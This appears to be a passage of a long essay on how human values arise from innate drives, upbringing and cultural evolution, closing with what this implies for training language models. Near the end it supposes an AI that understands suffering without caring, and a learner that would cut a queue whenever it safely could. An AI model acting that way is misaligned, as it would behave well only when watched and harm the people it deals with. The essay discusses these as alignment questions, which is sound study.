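Punishment can change people's innate drives over generations, as well as their behaviour. In a village that bans eel, someone who keeps breaking the ban may lose friends, helpers and chances to marry, and so leave fewer children than neighbours who obey. If people partly inherit their readiness to obey, those who follow rules easily will slowly become more common in the village. Premise 2 of the regress objection, that earlier people had the same innate drives as a child born today, would then be false over a long enough period, partly because of culture.

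### How norms could change the drives

In gene-culture coevolution, culture affects which genes spread, and genes affect which culture spreads. The textbook example is milk digestion. Most mammals lose much of their ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but many people with dairying ancestors keep it for life because of genes that spread after dairying began. Rigoli notes that researchers have recently questioned the usual explanation. They found that Europeans used milk for thousands of years before the genes became common, and they think most of the selection for the genes was due to famine and disease. Even so, the genes would have been no use to people without milk.

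Chudek and Henrich, in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, apply the same reasoning to social life. Their account runs roughly as follows:

1. Knowledge of tools, fire and food built up until nobody could have worked it all out alone. People who were good at learning from others did better.
2. People who copied their neighbours came to behave like them, and it began to pay to fit in. Someone who used the wrong gesture for a viper, or went to the wrong camp, was in trouble.
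3. Groups enforced their norms. People who quickly noticed the local rules and kept them avoided punishment. Shame and guilt led them to protect or repair their reputations, and pride made it pleasant to live up to the group's ideals.
4. Competition between groups, discussed earlier, spread cooperative norms, so more people lived in places where helping others paid. Genes for helpful dispositions could then spread within those groups.

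The process reinforces itself, because people who learn norms easily also uphold them more firmly, which makes learning them still more important. It can even favour people who want to keep a rule for its own sake, since someone who works out each time whether they could get away with eating forbidden eel will sometimes be wrong.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021) discuss a related hypothesis, self-domestication. Its best-known advocate, the primatologist Richard Wrangham, argues that our ancestors banded together to kill their most violent men, and that humans became tamer as a result, much as dogs did when people stopped breeding from those that bit. If that is right, earlier enforcement helped shape people's tempers as well as their sense of shame.

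Neither hypothesis implies that genes came to specify particular norms. Boyd and Richerson explain in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* why genes probably couldn't. They think a troop of baboons moved from the Okavango wetlands to the Namibian desert would soon behave much like the local baboons, because baboons are born with most of what they need to know. A person left on an Arctic beach with driftwood and sealskins would almost certainly fail to make a kayak. People live in too many different places for genes to carry the instructions, so a young Aleut has to copy an elder's kayak but can't test most of its features. Natural selection therefore favoured the trust in custom that also preserves eel bans. If culture changed our drives, it may mainly have made us readier to adopt whatever norms we find, which would leave the content of those norms more open than before.

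Whether this matters for premise 2 depends on the time available. Suppose one person in a hundred carries a gene that makes it easier to live by rules, and carriers leave 1 per cent more surviving children than other people. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, carriers make up only 1.2 per cent of the population. They reach half after about 460 generations, or about 11,500 years. Real dispositions depend on many genes, and selection is rarely so steady, but the example shows how drives could stay almost constant over a few centuries and change a great deal over prehistory.

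The evidence on recent genetic change is mixed. Carruthers, in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, cites research suggesting that most human genetic change in the last 10,000 years has concerned diet and immunity, in which case early farmers would have had drives much like ours. Chudek and Henrich cite other work suggesting that human genetic evolution has sped up. But the regress has to go back much further than farming. Chudek and Henrich think people may have relied heavily on culture for hundreds of thousands of years or longer, and the people who inherited no norms must have lived before norms had any effect on genetic selection, so their D in the earlier invented example might have been well below 1.

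Nobody can measure how much shame an ancestor felt, so we don't know how large the change was. Hunger and pain are far older than our species, so the founders surely felt both. But the drives we can most safely attribute to them explain the least about morality. Pain explains why the founders disliked being hit, but not why they minded when someone else was hit. For that, the regress objection depends on drives such as sympathy, whose age is much less certain.

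### How much of norm psychology is inborn

Chudek and Henrich's "norm-psychology" is much the same as the inborn norm system mentioned earlier, and much of their evidence for it comes from children. Children who are shown how to open a box copy even the steps that obviously do nothing, whereas chimpanzees skip them. Young children will infer a rule after seeing someone do something once, then object when somebody else does it differently. In brain-scanning studies of adults, cooperating and punishing in locally approved ways activated the same reward areas as getting money.

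Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, accepts that norms are vital to human life but doubts that we inherit any mental machinery specialized for them. All societies might have norms because people everywhere face similar problems and have similar general abilities. Reading is also important, and we know that no gene evolved for it. The fact that children start following norms early also proves little, unless they know more than they could have learned by that age. Adults teach children a lot about norms without meaning to. For instance, when Western parents talk through a picture book with a child, they mention fairness more often when explaining why one should help members of one's own group than when explaining why one should help outsiders.

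Heyes also points out that people mix up what is common with what is right. Children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another, and some explained that it wasn't allowed. We wouldn't expect this if children had a special mechanism for detecting rules, since such a mechanism should distinguish what people must do from what they usually do.

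On Heyes's alternative account, young children learn to follow norms the way they and many other animals learn everything else. A Victorian child who stands up when an adult enters the room gets a smile. With repetition, standing becomes a habit, and eventually the child enjoys it whether or not anyone smiles. Later, by talking with other people, children learn to think about rules as rules, and even learn emotions such as guilt and righteous indignation. Heyes calls a way of thinking that people acquire from their culture a "cognitive gadget". Genes contribute only general traits, such as an interest in faces and voices, and a better memory and greater sensitivity to social rewards than other primates have.

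A 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom once seemed to support the idea of an inborn moral sense. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Chudek and Henrich cite this line of research to support their view. But critics noticed that the climber bounced at the top, and a team in New Zealand found that infants tended to prefer whichever character appeared with the bouncing.

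Kelsey Lucca and many collaborators then repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and had usable results from 567. Among those who saw a character helped or hindered, 49 per cent chose the helper, which is what we would expect if they had chosen at random. Other infants saw the same pushing done to a lifeless object, and 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up, which didn't differ significantly from chance either.

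This is strong evidence against the original result, at least at the size first reported. It doesn't show that infants lack social drives. A preference for helpers may be weak or develop later, and a baby who doesn't prefer a helpful wooden character over an unhelpful one may still love being smiled at. But the finding removes one of the best-known reasons for thinking that the founders of human norms were born preferring kind people to unkind ones.

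The regress objection faces a problem whichever account of norm psychology is right. If Chudek and Henrich are right, the founders lacked some of the dispositions that lead today's children to adopt norms, so premise 2 is false. Premise 2 is more plausible on Heyes's account, because the founders could have been born much more like us. But that account also makes upbringing more important, since a child without elders would lack guilt and indignation, and perhaps even the idea of a rule.

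### How few drives might be enough

Before developing the theory of social drives described earlier, Byrnes argued with another writer on AI about how many drives people are born with. The other writer thought a few were enough, including curiosity and what AI researchers call empowerment, the desire to keep one's options open and have some control over what happens. Most other motives would then follow from learning. Babies have no concept of death, for example, but once they learn what it is, they will want to avoid it if they value having options. People would want high status because it gives them more power to do what they want. Guilt would be regret felt by someone with empathy, and revenge would be what people plan when they are angry.

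Byrnes replied that people take revenge because they intensely want it, not because they once noticed that it benefits them. Some of them wreck everything else they care about to get it. Revenge, pride and a sense of fairness also suit life in small groups of hunter-gatherers very well, which would be a strange coincidence if they came from general learning. Curiosity alone doesn't determine what people are curious about, so a curious baby could spend its life studying pebbles or clouds. Byrnes thought that babies must also have something inborn that directs their attention to people, such as the detectors in the later theory.

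Their disagreement narrowed as they talked. The other writer agreed that anger and empathy have inborn parts, and Byrnes agreed that people mostly learn to avoid death. Byrnes was also open to the idea that a few circuits, or even one, might explain most social feelings, and the later theory attributes four kinds of social reward to one circuit.

A short list of drives would make premise 2 more plausible but premise 3 less plausible. Curiosity is common among mammals, so the founders almost certainly had it. But curiosity and a wish for options don't favour sharing meat over keeping it, so they can't explain why people settled on one norm rather than the other. A longer list that included inborn feelings about fairness and revenge would explain more about the norms, but natural selection is more likely to have altered those feelings since norms began.

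### Whether culture enters through the drives

In 2025 Byrnes discussed a similar question with a researcher who works on neuroscience and machine learning. The researcher suggested that people learn most of their morality from culture, using the brain's predictive model of the world, rather than getting it from inborn social instincts. The brain constantly predicts what it will see and hear next, and it learns from its mistakes without needing any reward. After years of hearing which acts people call cruel, someone will get good at predicting what they will call cruel next. The researcher pointed out that for most of history people ignored suffering right in front of them, so concern for distant strangers can hardly come from instinct alone.

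Byrnes thought this described how language models absorb culture, but not how people do. People absorb culture because their drives make them want to, and they especially want to take on the habits and tastes of those they look up to, as we would expect from Approval Reward. He thought compassion needs more explanation than indifference to suffering, because we are indifferent to nearly everything, such as whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves. Nobody has started a movement about counting leaves, but a movement to help distant strangers builds on inborn compassion, just as xenophobia builds on other inborn feelings.

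People can predict a culture's judgements without sharing them. A historian can learn what a medieval bishop would have thought of usury and still see nothing wrong with charging interest. People with psychopathic traits may be a more informative case. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, so they had evidently learned their society's moral judgements but hadn't come to care about them in the usual way. This fits Byrnes's view that caring requires certain drives, but it isn't decisive, because Heyes cites evidence that psychopaths are also worse than others at ordinary learning.

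But a weaker version of the researcher's point still holds. People can't care about the far future, or about the equality of all souls, until somebody gives them the idea. Byrnes accepted that innate feelings push people in several directions at once, and that where they end up may not be fully determined. If children take up culture because they admire certain adults, their drives explain why they do so, but the content of that culture still depends on the adults. This resembles the second earlier formula, in which culture has no effect without drives.

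Carruthers proposes a mechanism that doesn't fit neatly on either side. We normally come to like something by experiencing it and finding that it leads to something good. Carruthers thinks that merely believing something is good or bad can also change how it feels to us, and much faster. People enjoy a wine more if they think it was expensive, and their brains' reward areas respond more strongly. Clean air smells unpleasant to people who expect body odour. In one experiment, children who only heard that "Squarefaces" were good and "Thinfaces" were bad developed matching attitudes towards these invented groups, but repeatedly seeing the groups alongside pleasant or unpleasant things had no such effect.

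Carruthers thinks this ability evolved because our ancestors lived in tribes of about a thousand adults with strong shared tastes and rules. A young adult who found the wrong things disgusting or admirable risked ridicule and exile, and couldn't wait years to learn each lesson by reward. The same mechanism would turn a belief that lying is forbidden into a bad feeling about lying. The feeling wouldn't need approval or disapproval to arise, though they could strengthen it later.

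The best evidence that the mechanism is general comes from cases where it does no good. People watched brief flashes on a screen, which they were told were the names of two holiday destinations, and pressed a button to choose one. Those who were then told they had chosen Paris over London liked Paris better afterwards, although they had made no real choice. Carruthers sees no advantage in this and regards it as a side effect of a mechanism that exists to pick up a tribe's values. This is plausible but, as Carruthers admits, speculative. Adults who enjoy expensive wine have also had decades to learn that price is a sign of quality. Carruthers's challenge to Heyes is harder to dismiss. If people gradually learn how to acquire values, through reward, someone has to explain how such slow learning could produce an ability that works at once and on almost anything.

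If Carruthers is right, the regress objection omits an important mechanism by covering only drives. Unlike a drive, this mechanism isn't tied to particular things. It makes anything feel as good or bad as people believe it is, and children get many of those beliefs from their elders. In another work, Carruthers suggests that human nature might best be thought of as "culture-enabling nature". Such a nature could be identical in every generation and still leave culture to supply most values.

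### How a borrowed value becomes rewarding

Rigoli's theory of cultural incentive learning concerns how people acquire new ends rather than new means. A child who learns that there is chocolate in the fridge has a new means to something they already wanted, whereas a child who comes to want to obey the local lord, even when obeying brings no benefit, has acquired a new end.

According to Rigoli, people come to value new things in two main ways. In conditioned reinforcement, something neutral acquires value because it repeatedly appears before something innately good or bad. In one experiment, rats learned that a visual signal came before sugar water, and researchers then used a drug to make them associate the sugar water with sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the signal, even though they no longer wanted the sugar water. In imitative incentive learning, people infer what somebody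 else wants and start to want it themselves. Children aged three to five at first worked no better for plastic discs, but they did work better after watching other children receive them.

Conditioned reinforcement clearly works through innate drives. A medieval French serf might come to value obedience because he suffered when he defied his lord. Imitation needs no reward or punishment, unless people find it innately pleasant to want what others want. Rigoli thinks this difference helps explain how values change. When society changes, new rewards and punishments begin to shift some people's values, while imitation keeps most people close to the old ones. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, for example, surviving peasants could demand better terms, and some historians believe they came to want freedom as well as higher pay.

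Neither process fully explains why values last when a person is alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, behaviour fades once the rewards stop. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, suggest that children keep their values by building an internal stand-in for their caregiver's reactions. They tested the idea in a simple computer simulation.

A simulated learner moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and one green square. It lost 0.045 points for each step forward. For the first 6,000 rounds, a caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached the green square, and then the caregiver left. A four-step trip to the green square therefore gained the learner 0.22 points while the caregiver was there and lost it 0.18 points afterwards. Once the caregiver had left, an ordinary learner soon stopped going to the green square.

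Another version of the learner also trained a separate neural network to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each situation. Once the caregiver had gone, the network's predictions took the place of the reward:

total reward = cost of moving + caregiver's reward (if present) + predicted reward (if the caregiver is absent)

This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also learn new things from its internal reward. After training with a single obstacle, it practised alone on grids with five, and did significantly better than a learner that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. Its results did not differ significantly from those of a learner that still received the caregiver's real rewards.

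Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tried a simple form of helping. A boulder blocked another character's way to its goal, and the caregiver rewarded the learner only when that character reached the goal, so the learner had to work out that it should move the boulder. Learners with the internal reward kept helping after the caregiver left, while those without it soon stopped.

The simulation shows that a learner can keep a value it got entirely from someone else. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner stipulate that the caregiver's approval counts as a reward, which is the point Byrnes and his critics disagree about, so the simulation can't show whether a child would need an inborn wish for approval. They also train the predicting network only on rewards from the time when the caregiver was present. If it kept learning after the caregiver left, it might learn that reaching the green square no longer brought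 any reward, and the value would fade. Children have to keep their values despite years of such evidence.

### What "the same drives" can mean

The word "drives" can mean whatever feels good or bad to a newborn. It can also mean a person's effective rewards, which are whatever teaches their brain at a given time, including rewards they have learned. The two can differ. For example, chilli burns every baby's mouth, but the psychologist Paul Rozin found that children in a Mexican highland village came to enjoy it at around five to eight years old. The village's dogs and pigs, which ate the same spicy scraps, did not. An adult from that village and one from Denmark may have been born with the same response to chilli, but chilli now rewards the villager and punishes the Dane.

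Premise 2 is most plausible as a claim about what newborns feel, and over recent history that claim may well be true. But adults decide which rules to keep, teach and enforce, and they act on their effective rewards. Everyone who has made or changed norms, except perhaps the very first people to make them, had rewards that earlier norms had helped to shape. So even if every generation was born with identical drives, premise 3 doesn't follow, because the people who built most of our culture were not guided by those drives alone.

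A defender of the regress objection can reply that every learned reward can still be traced back to an innate one. In the simulation, this is true only in that the learner innately cares about the caregiver's approval. Nothing innate makes it favour green squares, and it would have come to want blue ones if the caregiver had preferred those.

Learned rewards can also go wrong in ways nobody intended. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal reward on only a twelfth of the data, the learner reached the green square less and less often after the caregiver left, even though its internal reward kept rising. It had learned to go round in loops because its faulty copy of the caregiver's approval happened to reward them. If it had then brought up another learner, it would have taught that learner to do the same, although neither its own inborn rewards nor its caregiver had ever favoured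 looping.

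## Whether appealing to upbringing removes the question or moves it

A pupil of the looping learner would loop because its teacher did, but that wouldn't explain why the teacher looped. The upbringing confound has the same limit. "Her parents taught her" may well explain why a woman thinks stealing is wrong, but her parents must have got the idea from somewhere too. Social scientists were arguing about how far back such explanations should go long before anyone trained an AI system.

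### Durkheim's case for stopping at society

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in 1895 that the cause of a social fact lies in earlier social facts and not in the minds of individuals. He used the term "social facts" for ways of acting and thinking that a society imposes on its members, such as laws, religious duties and marriage customs. The argument appears in a chapter of *The Rules of Sociological Method* reprinted as *Durkheim on How to Explain Society*.

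One argument was that people experience norms as pressure from outside, often against their own wishes, so the norms can't come from within them. This is weak, because the pressure on one person comes from other people, who have drives of their own. A better argument was that a whole can have properties that its parts lack. A living cell consists only of molecules, none of which is alive. Similarly, even though societies consist only of individuals, it doesn't follow that individual psychology explains what societies do.

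Durkheim's best argument was that human nature is too general to explain why a society has the form it has. People with the same nature have organised families, property and government in many ways, so human nature "does not call for one social form rather than another". Durkheim also thought most sociologists had mistaken effects for causes. They explained the family by parental love and sexual jealousy, but living in a certain kind of family might produce those feelings.

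Durkheim considered something very close to the regress objection. A critic might accept that society now shapes its members but insist that people first formed societies for reasons in their own nature. Durkheim replied that every known society grew out of an earlier one without a break. He argued that we would have to go back to the origins of the first societies to test the critic's claim, and that whatever we guessed about them wouldn't change how we should study recorded history. That is sensible advice for a historian, but it doesn't settle whether the critic is right about why people first formed societies.

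### Tooby and Cosmides's reply

Tooby and Cosmides pressed that question in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), a founding text of evolutionary psychology. They set out the reasoning they thought most social scientists had inherited from Durkheim. According to this reasoning, babies are much the same everywhere but adults differ greatly from place to place, and something constant can't explain a difference. Babies also lack adults' complicated ideas, so those ideas must come from outside, and the surrounding culture existed before the baby did.

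Tooby and Cosmides asked what creates culture if culture creates the individual. The usual answer was earlier culture, which they thought explained very little. Whatever a person does, a researcher can nearly always find someone nearby who did it first and call that person the source. They compared the word "learning" to "protoplasm", biologists' old name for the substance that supposedly made things alive. The word sounded like an explanation but only named what biologists had yet to explain. "Upbringing" can easily be used in the same way.

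They also rejected the reasoning itself. Babies have no teeth either, and nobody concludes that children get teeth from their parents' example. To show that something all people share can help explain how groups differ, they imagined aliens replacing every human with an identical jukebox. Each jukebox holds thousands of songs and plays one based on the date, time and location. All the jukeboxes in Rio would play one song and all those in Beijing another. A jukebox that moved from Rio to Beijing would seem to adopt the local fashion, although no jukebox had learned from another.

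Tooby and Cosmides call patterns of this sort evoked culture. Nettle's *Beyond nature versus culture* describes grasshoppers that come close to the jukebox, growing dark on burnt ground and green on grass, whatever colour their parents were. Nettle also describes a possible human case. Men tend to prefer heavier women in places where food is scarce, and researchers found that male students did too when they were hungry. If all human norms worked this way, elders would hardly matter, and the upbringing confound would disappear. But a jukebox always plays the same song in the same circumstances, whereas societies with similar surroundings and technology often have different institutions.

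Tooby and Cosmides called their jukebox analogy "unrealistically extreme" and agreed that people also reconstruct a good deal of culture by watching one another. In the recent *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, Nettle and Heintz accept their general approach but give three reasons why the jukebox can't account for cultural variety. First, experience changes the mental machinery itself, as when learning to read puts parts of the visual brain to a new use. Second, people respond to one another, so a small difference between two communities can grow into a large one within decades. Third, culture changes the conditions in which the next generation lives, for instance by introducing writing or new laws.

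Nettle and Heintz also point out that the word "norm" never appears in Tooby and Cosmides's 119 pages. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use Tooby and Cosmides's argument to support the regress objection, which is mainly about norms.

Nettle and Heintz think that how tightly human minds restrict culture varies from case to case. Words for relatives differ enormously between languages, but no known language has one word that covers exactly sons and mothers-in-law. Modern Westerners who were shown lists of offences from ancient Sumerian and Chinese laws guessed which ones carried heavier punishments much better than chance. They couldn't have guessed so well if the laws were arbitrary. But they were ranking offences already listed for them, which is easier than working out what a Sumerian would have considered an offence.

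### Three questions about a norm

Durkheim and his critics disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly answering different questions:

- Why do humans have norms at all?
- Why does this group have these norms rather than others?
- Why does this person hold them?

Upbringing can't explain why humans have norms at all, since people can only be brought up with norms that already exist. Most of that explanation has to come from drives and inborn ways of learning. Besides the accounts of the first norms described earlier, Nettle and Heintz suggest one based on choosing partners. People have long depended on others to hunt, fight and raise children with, and a predictable partner saves trouble. A Parisian who invites a friend for eight o'clock can expect the friend at about quarter past, and neither has to ask whether the cheese comes before dessert. People therefore have reason to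 notice who follows local customs, even trivial ones, and to care about what others notice. This could explain why people have such customs, though not why they have the particular ones they do.

We need a group's history and circumstances to explain why it has these norms rather than others. Drives make some norms much more likely than others, but the evidence on punishment and sharing showed that they leave much undetermined. Nettle and Heintz compare changes in norms to bargaining. People's basic concerns stay much the same, while wealth, technology and the chance to go elsewhere affect who can insist on what.

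Upbringing is most useful for explaining why a particular person holds a norm. A woman who thinks stealing is wrong might have had different views about, for example, marrying a cousin if she had grown up in a nearby community. Her drives and ways of learning explain why upbringing affects her so much more than it affects a cat raised in the same home.

The two sides often answer different questions. People who raise the upbringing confound usually want to know why a person holds certain values, and they are right that elders are a large part of the answer. The regress objection is strongest when the question is why norms exist at all. It goes wrong when people take an answer to that question as also explaining why a group has its particular norms.

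### A rumour, a copied book and a loop

Tracing upbringing back from children to parents to grandparents is a regress, but some regresses are harmless because they end in a first case that needs a different kind of explanation. If a rumour about an accident passes through twenty people, we can trace it back to someone who believed it because they saw the accident, not because someone told them.

Other regresses never reach an answer. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a geometry book that had always existed, with each copy made from an earlier one. We could explain each copy by the one before it, but we would never learn why there was such a book or why it was about geometry. "Culture comes from earlier culture" likewise fails to explain why there are norms at all. The previous copy may still explain why a copy contains a particular misprint, since both may contain it, and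 Durkheim's rule works for questions of that kind.

According to the regress objection, tracing culture back far enough leads to people who had drives but no norms, and so to a starting point outside culture, much as tracing a rumour back leads to a witness. But a rumour that changes each time someone repeats it may owe little to the witness. Similarly, even if the first people's drives fully explained the first norms, later accidents, conquests and inventions could have supplied most of what a child learns today.

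There may not even be a clear beginning. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) note that birds evolved to migrate because of the seasons, but migration doesn't change the seasons, so the influence runs one way. With the peacock's tail, it runs both ways. Peahens' taste for showy tails made the tails evolve, and differences between males' tails made the taste worth having. Either could have started the process. Laland and colleagues call this reciprocal causation and give human examples too. Some human activities created breeding grounds for the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and the spread of the disease favoured genes for resisting it. People also responded by learning to make the insecticide DDT, which changed their surroundings again.

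Dickins and Barton (2012), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, object that standard evolutionary theory already covered such cases. They may be right, but they are questioning whether biologists need a new concept, and both sides accept that the loops exist.

Durkheim noticed a loop in which people punish a crime because it offends strong shared feelings, and the punishment helps keep those feelings strong. If gene-culture coevolution has shaped people's readiness to feel shame, a much slower loop also runs between norms and the drives themselves. In either loop, knowing what came first would do little to explain why the result looks as it does. A peacock's tail might have begun with a slight preference for long feathers, but we couldn't predict the eye-spots from that preference. The regress objection depends on drives having come before culture, but even if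 they did, it wouldn't follow that they account for what culture became.

### Necessary causes and specific ones

A radio plays nothing unless its power switch is on, but the tuning dial determines which station we hear. In *Causation in biology* (2010), the philosopher James Woodward describes this kind of difference as one of causal specificity. A cause is highly specific if changing it in many small ways would change the effect in many corresponding ways. The switch is necessary for every programme but not at all specific, since it can only turn the radio on or off.

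Calcott's *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (2017) applies the idea to developing bodies. A single protein may set off the growth of a whole body part, but if it acts only as a switch, biologists say it merely permits the growth. Durkheim thought of human nature in nearly the same way, as something that makes social life possible without giving it any particular form.

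However, innate drives do more than make culture possible. They also limit the norms a society is likely to develop. Drives hardly vary between societies, so they explain few of the differences we find, but if they did vary, norms might vary with them. Nettle and Heintz mention research showing that food taboos around the world apply mainly to meat, which disgusts people more readily than other foods do. A species that felt the same disgust at roots and leaves would probably have banned different things.

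Suppose a village can get sixteen foods, eight from animals and eight from plants, and bans just one. If disgust guarantees that the banned food comes from an animal, it halves the possibilities once, from sixteen to eight. The elders' tradition then halves them three more times, from eight to one, so by this count tradition is the more specific cause of the ban. But the result depends on which alternatives we consider. If we asked why the village bans any food at all, we would compare people with creatures that don't care what their neighbours eat, and drives would matter far more.

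### Three processes that might count as the objective

The regress objection suggests that once we look behind upbringing, we will find innate drives supplying the objective that produced human values. But at least three processes have a claim to be that objective:

| Process | What it favours | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on genes | Genes whose carriers leave more descendants | Inborn drives and ways of learning |
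| Reward within a lifetime | Thoughts and actions that lead to something the person finds good | That person's brain |
| Selection among norms | Norms that people readily learn, like or enforce, or that help groups succeed | The culture in which children grow up |

Reward within a lifetime is the closest match to a training objective, because it responds to what a learner does and adjusts that same learner. But the match is loose, since people have many sources of reward, these change as they acquire new tastes, and they also learn a good deal by prediction, without reward.

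As Pope argued, selection on genes doesn't directly adjust anyone's values, although its single criterion makes it look more like an objective.

Selection among norms fits the word worst. Laland and colleagues describe one view of cultural evolution in which pieces of knowledge reproduce at different rates, much as genes do. But norms can spread for unrelated reasons. One may spread because children remember it easily, another because a rich family enforces it, and a third because the people who had it won a war, so we can't rank all three on a single measure. Selection among norms also acts on what children encounter rather than directly on the children.

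The processes can favour different outcomes, as they do with family size. Nettle and Heintz say researchers agree that today's small families don't maximise the number of descendants people leave, even allowing for the extra that parents can give each child. Selection on genes would therefore favour larger families in rich countries. Yet small families have spread across the world, partly because women respond to their own prospects and partly because the people they know influence them. In one study, the average education of the women in a woman's social circle helped predict how many children she had or wanted, even after accounting for her own education.

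The processes also affect one another. When a child reaches for forbidden food and gets a frown, the frown works as a punishment because of the child's drives, or because of what the child has learned from earlier frowns. But the village's norms determine which foods earn a frown. Selection among norms thus helps determine what earns a reward within a lifetime. So if we explain a value by upbringing, we still have to ask which processes produced it, both in the child and in the elders' norms. The regress objection is right that the question moves, but the question doesn't move back to drives alone.

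### Two bans on eel

A real taboo on eel illustrates these distinctions. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and Natalie Henrich published a study of food taboos in Fiji, where custom forbids pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat moray eel, shark and several other sea creatures. These animals can carry dangerous toxins. The Henrichs estimated that the taboos cut a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent while breastfeeding. Some of the reasons women gave were unrelated to poison, such as that eating shark would give the baby rough skin.

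A particular Fijian woman avoids eel mostly because her mother, her grandmother or a respected older woman told her to. This does not explain why people have food taboos at all, when what someone eats seems to be their own business. Nettle and Heintz suggest that breaking a taboo, even in private, shows how little a person cares about what matters to others, and so what sort of partner they would make. It also does not explain why these communities banned eel rather than some harmless fish. That explanation must include the toxins in the local waters, which are not a product of drives or upbringing.

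All three processes probably contributed. Selection on genes may have favoured people who trusted experienced elders. Reward within a lifetime gives a woman a reason to obey the taboo, since she will want to avoid disapproval. Without the taboo, it might well teach her to eat eel, because she could enjoy many safe meals before one made her ill. Families who kept the taboo would have suffered less poisoning, so they may have had more surviving children to teach it to, and perhaps more imitators. This would be selection among norms, although nobody recorded it.

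The headman's ban in the invented village may have begun much like the Fijian one, and the villagers also learned the rule from their elders and disliked being scolded. But eel was harmless in the village all along, while in Fiji it went on poisoning people. Someone who studied a child from each place could know everything about their drives and what their elders had taught them, and still not know which child had good reason to avoid eel.

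## What follows for AI systems that receive the culture without the drives

A language model can list the sea creatures that the Fijian taboo covers and explain why they are dangerous, although it has never faced a grandmother's disapproval or become ill from eating fish. Before language models, everyone who learned a culture had human drives. Language models learn from the written part of human culture and have no human reward circuitry. Premise 2 of the regress objection, that everyone in the chain had the same innate drives, is therefore false of them.

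Developers train language models in two broad stages. Pretraining is the word-guessing mentioned at the start, done on an enormous amount of text. The model actually guesses tokens, which are words or parts of words. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect what people think of an answer or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers call these scores rewards but don't build in anything like hunger, pain or the pleasure of seeing a friend smile.

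The dispute about upbringing affects what developers should work on. If people get their values mainly from culture, better text might be enough to give an AI good values. If values come mainly from drives, developers should concentrate on training rewards. And if culture works only on a learner with the right drives, good text could fail completely for an AI that lacks them.

### The detached lever

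In 2008 Yudkowsky argued against the idea of making an AI kind by giving it loving parents. He compared it to a science-fiction plot in which heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pry off the lever that switches this ability on, and take it to their own ship, which can then do the same. The plot is absurd because the lever does nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thought that a kind but firm upbringing likewise works because children are born with machinery that responds to it. People overlook this machinery because it is hidden and nearly the same in everyone, while upbringings visibly vary.

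Yudkowsky also pointed out that responding to surroundings takes more machinery than ignoring them. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather has to sense the cold and connect it to hair growth, while an animal that is always furry needs neither ability. Someone who watched the fur appear might still think the weather alone caused it. Likewise, a child who becomes kind when treated kindly must have a complicated inborn response to kindness. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be easier to build an AI that was kind whatever its upbringing than one that became kind because of it. In the earlier invented example, this corresponds to the formula in which culture has no effect on a learner without drives.

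Part of the argument is outdated. Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really going to write out, line by line, the reactions of a sullen teenager. Language models can now produce such reactions because they learned them from text, without anyone programming them in. But the general point still holds, because text has this effect only when a training procedure turns it into behaviour. Storing the same text on a hard disk doesn't change what the disk does. Language models have machinery that responds to culture, but it differs from a child's, so we can't assume that the same lessons will have the same results.

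In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to history. They say that another species would have reacted differently to each historical event, and that these differences would have compounded. They also suggest that people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe because they use their own brain as a model of the other person's. An AI has no toes or pain of its own to draw on, so it has to learn about this kind of pain as a fact about an unfamiliar creature. It could then understand suffering very well without being distressed by it.

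*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, another part of the supplement, adds that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. That is true, but drunkenness depends on alcohol in the blood, while kindness has more to do with how someone behaves, including when helping requires sacrifice and nobody is watching. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether a model that imitates kind people would still act kindly in such cases.

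### Imitation and reinforcement

Byrnes agrees that children need inborn machinery to absorb culture, but thinks that language models can absorb it without that machinery. As Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), pretraining on text where the next letter is "a" makes the model more likely to output "a". Nothing in the brain turns observation into behaviour so directly. A pretrained model imitates people without needing a motive, such as the admiration that leads children to copy others.

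Byrnes had earlier used this difference in an argument with a researcher who thought an AI could have something like a human childhood. Suppose a family raises a video camera attached to an AI that learns to predict what it will see and hear next. When the mother says "How are", the AI might finish her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?" It would learn to talk like the mother because it hears her talk. If its designers gave it a hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict what the mother says. The other researcher suggested letting several language models exchange useful information, so that honest ones would find more partners. Byrnes objected that these models would already have learned from huge amounts of human writing, which is nothing like a childhood.

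A learner without imitation or social drives gets only information from watching people. Byrnes imagines such a learner seeing a man queue for ice cream. It learns that people who queue get ice cream, and it will queue if it wants some. But it doesn't come to feel that it ought to queue, and it will push in if it finds a safe way to do so.

Byrnes estimates that when a current language model does something impressive, 99 per cent of the explanation is that people would have written something similar. To support this, Byrnes makes up some probabilities of a model producing a correct proof of a hard theorem:

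- before any training, 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>
- after pretraining, 0.1 per cent
- after training on people's or an AI's preferences, 1 per cent
- after reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check, 30 per cent.

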